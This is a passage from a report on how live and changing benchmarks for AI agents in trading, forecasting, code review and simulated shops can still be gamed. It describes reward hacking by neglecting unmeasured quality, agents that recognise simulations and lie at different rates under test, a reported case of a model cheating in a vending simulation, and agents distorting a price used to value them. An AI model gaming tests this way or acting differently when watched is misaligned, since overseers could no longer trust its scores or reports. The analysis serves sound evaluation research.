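A measure that is hard to manipulate can still measure the wrong thing, since programmers may act on easy suggestions and postpone important ones. Zhang and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, experts judged 150 comments without knowing how the programmers had responded. Across 11 tools, the share of comments the experts found accurate had a rank correlation of 0.69 with precision. Second, the researchers ran the tools on a fixed set of 50 pull requests with 136 problems that experts had already identified. The precision rankings from this set and the original test had a correlation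 of 0.69 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.94), but the F1 rankings had a correlation of −0.05.

The evidence therefore supports the benchmark's precision scores but not its default ranking. Zhang and colleagues explain that programmers and outside experts disagree about which problems a review should catch, which affects recall. That is plausible, but a team choosing a tool by F1 score still has to decide whose judgment to trust. Two of the researchers also work for companies whose tools the benchmark ranks, including Greptile, which came second for precision.

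The fixed set is useful for checking changes that appear in the live data, because it tests the tools on identical problems before and after. The software detected eight sudden shifts in tools' daily scores, and five of them matched updates that the companies had announced. Zhang and colleagues had fixed-set results from before and after five of the eight shifts. In all five cases, the fixed-set scores moved in the same direction as the live scores, which would happen by chance one time in 32.

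### Less memory, more luck

The protection against memorisation usually comes at a price in noise. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simple model, the score is skill plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions, the share of an agent's lead over the average that reflects skill is, on average,

variance of skill / (variance of skill + variance of noise)

When the two variances are equal, only half the lead is real, so an agent that beats the average by 10 points should beat it by about 5 in the next test.

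Memorisation adds a third component to the score on a fixed benchmark. The table uses made-up numbers to compare a fixed benchmark with live tests of different lengths. Skill has a standard deviation of 1 across agents, and the three components are independent.

| Test | Standard deviation of memorisation | Standard deviation of noise | Share of a lead that is skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | 1 | 0.5 | 44% |
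| Live, 50 days | 0 | 2 | 20% |
| Live, 160 days | 0 | 1.1 | 44% |
| Live, 200 days | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Live, 800 days | 0 | 0.5 | 80% |

In this example, a 50-day live test removes memorisation but identifies skill less well than the contaminated benchmark. The live test would have to run for 160 days to do equally well. A short live test can therefore reduce the causal variant of Goodhart's law while making the regressional variant worse.

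If developers put more effort into the fixed benchmark and the standard deviation of memorisation rises to 2, only 19% of a lead on that benchmark comes from skill, slightly less than in the 50-day live test. Running the live test for longer also averages out luck, whereas repeating the fixed test doesn't remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the answers.

*Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends estimating the winner's true value with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first's. A later live period can provide that measure, as sealed data did for Dehkordi and colleagues, but only if market conditions don't favour the same agents in both periods.

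The calculation is also too optimistic when extreme luck is common. With normally distributed noise, the same share of a lead is real whether the lead is small or large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often very large gaps occur between the measure and the goal, known as the tails of the gap's distribution. They distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further brings no benefit, from a strong form, in which it does harm. Long tails make both forms more likely.

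Trading returns have long tails, especially when agents can borrow, so the highest return in a contest may owe the least to skill. Organisers can shorten the tails by limiting borrowing. They could also rank agents by the number of weeks in which they beat a simple portfolio, so that a huge win counts no more than a small one. But that rule would favour an agent that makes small gains in most weeks and occasionally loses almost everything.

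## How changing tests can still be gamed

Entrants who know that luck largely decides the top places can deliberately take more risk. They can also enter many times, choose which months to report, or exploit differences between the test's market and a real one. New prices and random seeds don't prevent this, because the rules of the contest stay the same. Most of these tactics are examples of the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, though an agent can use some of them without anyone intending it.

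### Taking risks for first place

Suppose two trading agents have normally distributed returns that average zero. One with a standard deviation of 5% has a 2.3% chance of gaining more than 10%. The other, with a standard deviation of 20%, has a 31% chance. In a contest against 19 lower-risk agents with independent results, the higher-risk agent would come first about a third of the time. It would come last just as often, but that carries no penalty if only the top places earn a prize.

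A risk-adjusted score blocks the simplest way to game a trading contest, which is to take bigger positions. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a live contest that ran for almost a year from March 2022, with 300,000 dollars in prizes for forecasting and investing. Every four weeks, teams could submit a new portfolio chosen from 50 US shares and 50 exchange-traded funds, betting on prices to rise or fall. The investment score was the return divided by its standard deviation, so doubling every position would double both and leave the score unchanged.

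A team could also game the contest by betting mainly on falling prices. Most teams bet mainly on rising prices, so such a team would probably finish far above or far below the rest. In *M6 Investment Challenge*, Staněk (2024) calculated how a team should invest if it cared only about coming first. It should start by betting mostly on falling prices. If it gets ahead, it should copy the other teams to protect its lead, and if it is far behind near the end, it should differ from them even more. The table shows how this strategy did in simulated contests of 163 teams.

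| Strategy | Average score | Chance of first place |
|---|---|---|
| Random portfolio, similar to a typical team's | 2.96 | 0.6% |
| Equal investment in all 100 assets | 6.37 | 0.1% |
| Portfolio based on slight knowledge of future returns | 11.76 | 1.5% |
| Portfolio aimed at first place | −6.78 | 1.9% |

The strategy with the worst average score won most often but also finished near the bottom unusually often. The equal-investment portfolio rarely won because it was too close to the average of the other portfolios to pull far ahead of them often. When Staněk used returns and portfolios from the real contest, the chance of winning rose to 5.9%, though prices did worse than usual that year, which probably helped.

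The real results fit this pattern. Teams with a below-median share of bets on rising prices took 24 of the 25 top-five places across the four quarterly rankings and the full-year ranking. Such teams were also common at the bottom. This is good evidence that the format rewarded being different, but it doesn't show that teams differed in order to win, since some may have expected prices to fall.

Forecasting contests have a similar problem. If ten rivals all give an event a probability of 0.7, an entrant who agrees with them but reports 0.75 will have the best score whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time. Their expected Brier score worsens only slightly, from 0.21 to 0.2125. *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1. In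 *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, Witkowski et al. (2021) warn that winner-take-all prizes encourage big risks. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found this incentive in Metaculus tournaments, which also gave forecasters a reason to withhold useful information from each other.

Agents can benefit from boldness without planning to game a test. *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that in games between different models, GPT-5.4, which played aggressively, won 30.8% of the time, while the more conservative Gemini and Qwen models won 8.1% and 12.1%. GPT-5.4's wins were smaller than when it played against copies of itself, so rare large gains don't explain its success. A developer who kept choosing the version with the most wins could still end up with a bolder agent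 than they wanted.

Organisers can base prizes on score instead of rank, but this only works if losses count too. A prize of 1 dollar for each percentage point gained, with nothing deducted for losses, would pay an average of 2 dollars to the cautious agent above and 8 dollars to the bold one. Deducting losses from a deposit would remove the bold agent's advantage but might discourage people from entering.

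*WOMAC* (2025) proposes keeping a single winner but scoring each forecaster against the most accurate combination of the other forecasters' predictions, which is less noisy than the outcomes. The incentives this creates are hard to analyse, and an agent that knows something everyone else has missed might get too little credit. In a simulator, testers can average 20 independent runs, which reduces a standard deviation of 20% to about 4.5% but costs 20 times as much.

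### Many entries and chosen periods

A developer can also create risk by entering several agents. If ten independent agents each have a 2.3% chance of gaining more than 10%, the chance that at least one does so is 21%. With the bolder agents, it is about 97%. Opposite bets work even better than independent ones. If one bold agent bets on rising prices and another makes the opposite bets, there is a 62% chance that one of them gains more than 10%. The developer can then advertise only the winner.

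M6 allowed each person to join only one team. The organisers also disqualified teams when there was enough evidence of private information sharing, which they treated as entering more than once. These rules require identity checks and can be unfair to a company with several different agents. An organiser could instead let developers enter any number of agents but publish all their results together. The Deflated Sharpe Ratio can correct for the number of attempts, but only if the organiser knows how many there were.

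Choosing the reporting period has much the same effect. Over a year, an agent with a true Sharpe ratio of zero will have an annualised ratio of about 2.1, on average, in its best quarter and about 5.6 in its best month. Even someone who doesn't want to mislead may find it hard to choose a fair period. Makridakis and colleagues give the example of Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, which did far better than the S&P 500 from 1965 to 2002 but about the same from 2003 to 2022.

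A live test is harder to game if its organizers set the dates in advance and don't let losing agents withdraw. In M6, if a team stopped submitting portfolios, its last one stayed in the contest. But 39 of the 163 teams that entered at the start never submitted a second portfolio, so the final ranking partly reflected portfolios that nobody was managing.

A company might also improve its product only when it expects to be tested. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a daily test such as CodeReviewBench, this would produce repeated sudden shifts in the product's public scores. Testing continuously costs more than testing yearly, and testers can't tell whether an improvement is temporary until it ends.

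### Prices that no market would offer

Paper trading can reward an agent for profits that it couldn't make with real money. Suppose buyers of a betting contract pay 11 cents and sellers receive 9 cents, so the latest trade is sometimes at 11 and sometimes at 9. If the harness fills every order at the latest price, an agent can buy at 9, sell at 11 and gain 22%. In the real market it would buy at 11, sell at 9 and lose 18%. An agent can come to trade this way without detecting the flaw, because a developer who keeps whichever version earns most will tend to select for this behaviour.

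*How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* shows how much these rules can affect rankings. It tested five language models and seven fixed strategies on the same simulated prices. In a volatile market with two assets and immediate fills at the closing price, the top five were all fixed strategies, including one that chose its investments at random. When the software delayed orders and made them affect the price, all five language models rose two to seven places, and the random strategy fell from fifth to tenth.

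The agreement between the two rankings was 0.21, compared with 0.82 in a calm market, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Each run had only 12 decisions, and the intervals around these figures overlap, so the difference between markets is uncertain. None of the strategies was meant to exploit the fills, so the experiment shows an opportunity for gaming but not an actual case of it.

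Returns alone may hide the effect of idealised fills. In another test, *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) found that such fills cut slippage, the cost of trading at a worse price than expected, from 4,306 to 271. Longer delays than in the standard setting lowered the average return by more than a fifth.

Testers can charge realistic trading costs and publish the ranking under several sets of rules. They can't easily correct the scores afterwards, because in the 12-strategy experiment a strategy's own trading costs and share of filled orders explained less than 2% of the variation in its lost return or its change in rank. Rerunning every agent under each set of rules is more reliable but multiplies the cost of a test.

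Another check is to run a small real-money account beside the paper one. One of the platforms in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* used mostly paper accounts of 10,000 dollars and a small amount of real capital. Comparing the two can reveal delays and the difference between buying and selling prices, but only for small orders.

### Tuning an agent to a public simulator

If a simulator's code is public, a developer could run it thousands of times before the official test, work out how customers respond to prices, and write the best prices into the agent's instructions. The agent would then do well under every seed without being able to find a good price itself. The program that easily beat every model in Business Arena was written by people who knew the simulator well, which suggests how valuable such knowledge can be.

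Recorded markets have the same weakness if developers can replay them as often as they like. *PredictionMarketBench* (2026) replays real orders and trades from prediction markets, and its first release contains only four episodes. The paper warns that repeated development on these episodes could lead to overfitting. The simulator also leaves out delays and strategic responses from other traders, so an agent tuned on it may rely on other traders not reacting.

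A developer can raise a model's score on a test by tuning the harness to that test, without making the model more capable. Zhang and colleagues put three combinations of models into one simple code-review harness, and each found 48 of the 136 known problems. In a different harness, the share found varied by 15.4 percentage points between four model families.

An organiser can keep a private version of the simulator with different rules as well as different seeds. For example, customers in the private version might care more about price. If an agent's score dropped much more than other agents' scores did, that would suggest its developer had tuned it to the public version. However, outsiders can't check private rules for mistakes the way OpenAI's engineers checked the public tests in SWE-bench Verified. The organiser can solve this by publishing each private version after use, but then has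 to build another.

### Influencing the outcome

A forecaster can sometimes improve its score by making the market less accurate. In the earlier Foresight Arena example, an agent that correctly forecast a probability of 0.7 when the market price was 0.6 beat the market's Brier score by 0.01 on average. If its owner sold enough contracts to push the price down to 0.5 just before the deadline, when the benchmark records the price, that lead would rise to 0.04. The owner would lose money by selling contracts for less than they were worth, but in a thin market the loss might be small compared with a prize or the value of the publicity.

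This weakness is theoretical, since Foresight Arena's published results come from simulated forecasts. An organiser could reduce it by averaging the price over several days and excluding markets with little trading. But an average lags behind the current price, so agents would get credit for news already reflected in that price. Excluding thinly traded markets would also remove obscure questions, where a good forecaster may have the most to add.

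Someone might also influence the event or record that decides a question. struct.to's *will alibabas qwen 3 max win the alpha arena season 1pt5 competition* lists a betting market on the winner of Alpha Arena's second round of contests, with 167 traders and about $26,000 in trades. The answer depended on the account values on the leaderboard of Nof1, which ran the contest. Anyone who could affect those values could in principle have bet on the result, though this doesn't mean anyone did.

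Organisers can forbid entrants and staff to bet on such questions, but they may not be able to trace every account. Asking about outcomes that many independent people produce, such as national unemployment, is safer. However, this rules out many questions about small companies and individual decisions, which may be what a business wants an agent to forecast.

### Agents that recognise a simulation

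An agent may behave differently if it recognises that its customers and suppliers are simulated, and there is some evidence that models do recognise this. The trade report *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* says that the models in the July 2026 vending contest recognised the simulation, and Claude Fable 5.2 recalled the benchmark's paper during its own test.

An agent that recognises a simulation might lie more because it regards the test as a game, or less because it expects someone to read its messages. Suppose an agent recognises the simulation in 80% of test runs and never mistakes a real shop for one. If it lies in 40% of the runs where it recognises the simulation and 5% of the others, testers will see lies in 33% of runs, although the rate in real shops would be 5%. If the two rates are reversed, testers will see lies in only 12% of runs, although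 the rate in real shops would be 40%.

When an agent recognises that it is in a simulation, its behaviour there is therefore weak evidence of how often it would misbehave elsewhere. The test can still show that the agent is capable of a scheme and willing to carry it out in some circumstances. According to the trade report, Andon Labs' co-founder also warned against comparing the models to people playing a video game, because it is less clear that models reliably tell simulation from reality and limit their actions accordingly. An agent that mistook a real shop for a simulation could do harm.

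Testers can't solve this by counting how often an agent writes that it is in a simulation, because it might recognise one without saying so. More realistic simulations help, but models may also get better at recognising them. Small, supervised trials in real businesses provide better evidence, but they are slow, and customers lose out from the agent's mistakes unless the tester compensates them.

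### What the score leaves out

Even an agent that can't tell whether it is in a test may neglect whatever the test doesn't measure. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, study this with a model from economics. An agent divides a limited amount of effort between several aspects of quality, and the test measures only some of them. Let w be the true importance of an aspect, r its weight in the score, and λ, a number between 0 and 1, the extent to which the score drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if the importance of each aspect were

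λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured aspect

(1 − λ)w for an unmeasured aspect.

Suppose profit and honest treatment of customers are equally important, each with w = 1, but the test measures only profit, with r = 1. If λ is 0.5, the agent acts as if profit had an importance of 1 and honesty 0.5. Suppose also that the quality of each is the square root of the effort the agent puts into it. The best division of effort is then half and half, but the agent puts 80% into profit and 20% into honesty.

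Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured aspect and normally puts in less. This isn't very surprising, because they assume the agent gives some weight to a score that omits those aspects. But the model helps explain why new seeds and new trading days don't prevent this neglect, since they don't change which aspects are measured.

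The problem may get worse as agents gain more tools. Wang and Huang assume that a fixed share of tool pairs create new ways for work to go wrong. Ten tools form 45 pairs, and 20 tools form 190. If testing effort grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools, the share of quality that testers measure approaches zero. In practice, some unmeasured aspects of quality will improve along with the measured ones, because careful work often helps both.

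An agent running a shop can game a profit test in two ways. It can neglect what the test doesn't measure, such as how quickly it answers complaints, which leaves the profit figure accurate. It can also make its accounts harder to check, which damages the test's ability to measure profit. Wang and Huang suggest that agents above some level of capability would put effort into this second kind of gaming, and that making them more capable could then leave their owners worse off. They label both claims conjectures because the claims need stronger assumptions and the proof is incomplete.

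Two GPT-6 Astra agents in CoffeeBench may be an example, since they influenced the market price used to value their stock. This shows that an agent's actions can distort a measurement, but a few runs can't establish that a capability threshold exists or where it lies.

### Profit, limits and penalties

Even if testers could measure profit perfectly, it would be a poor target on its own, because it leaves out costs to other people, such as customers denied a refund, and anything that happens after the test ends. Most owners want profit only within certain limits, so a test of profit alone doesn't measure what they want.

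One response is to subtract a penalty from the score for each violation testers detect. To make lying unprofitable, the penalty must exceed the gain from a lie divided by the chance of detection. If an agent gains 300 dollars from a lie and testers detect one lie in ten, the penalty must exceed 3,000 dollars. Wang and Huang's model also implies that an agent will put too little effort into honesty, even when it is measured, if its weight in the score is lower than its true importance. This holds at least when effort improves every aspect of quality in the same way.

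The environment itself can penalize misconduct. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents compete for points called karma, and the removal of a post can set them back. The two agents that relied most on harmful posts finished ninth and tenth, and their gains were the least steady. Both were Gemma models, so they might have done badly with a different strategy too. Even so, the result suggests that misconduct doesn't necessarily help agents when the environment penalizes it.

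A hard limit instead blocks a forbidden action or disqualifies the run, however much the agent earned. Software can easily enforce a spending limit, but detecting a lie in an email requires judgment. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in 10,000, it would disqualify about 39% of honest runs with 5,000 messages. To prevent this, people would have to review the flagged messages, which adds cost and delay. Hard limits also cover only the conduct that testers thought to forbid.

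Hard limits are better than penalties for fraud, price-fixing and deliberate lies, because an agent can offset a penalty with enough sales, and no profit should make up for these. Penalties make more sense for problems of degree, such as late deliveries. Even a good business is occasionally late, and an owner might reasonably accept a few more delays in return for lower prices.

The table lists the main ways to game a changing test, apart from look-ahead leaks, which mainly affect replays.

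| Route | Tests most at risk | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks for rank | Live contests and simulations with one run per agent | Average many runs, or make losses count | More computing, or fewer entrants |
| Entering many agents | Public contests of any kind | Limit entries, or publish all of a developer's results | Identity checks |
| Choosing the period | Live tests and replays | Fix the dates and keep inactive agents in the ranking | Some results describe abandoned agents |
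| Exploiting unrealistic fills | Paper trading and replays | Charge realistic costs and compare several sets of rules | Better market data and repeated runs |
| Tuning to the test | Public simulators and replays | Use a private version with different rules | Outsiders can't check it before release |
| Influencing outcomes | Forecasting and trading in thin markets | Average prices and exclude questions that entrants can affect | Fewer questions and less current prices |
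| Recognising the simulation | Simulated businesses and economies | Add small, supervised trials in real businesses | Slow results and some risk to customers |
| Neglecting what the score omits | All tests | Measure conduct as well as profit, with hard limits on serious violations | Human review and false alarms |
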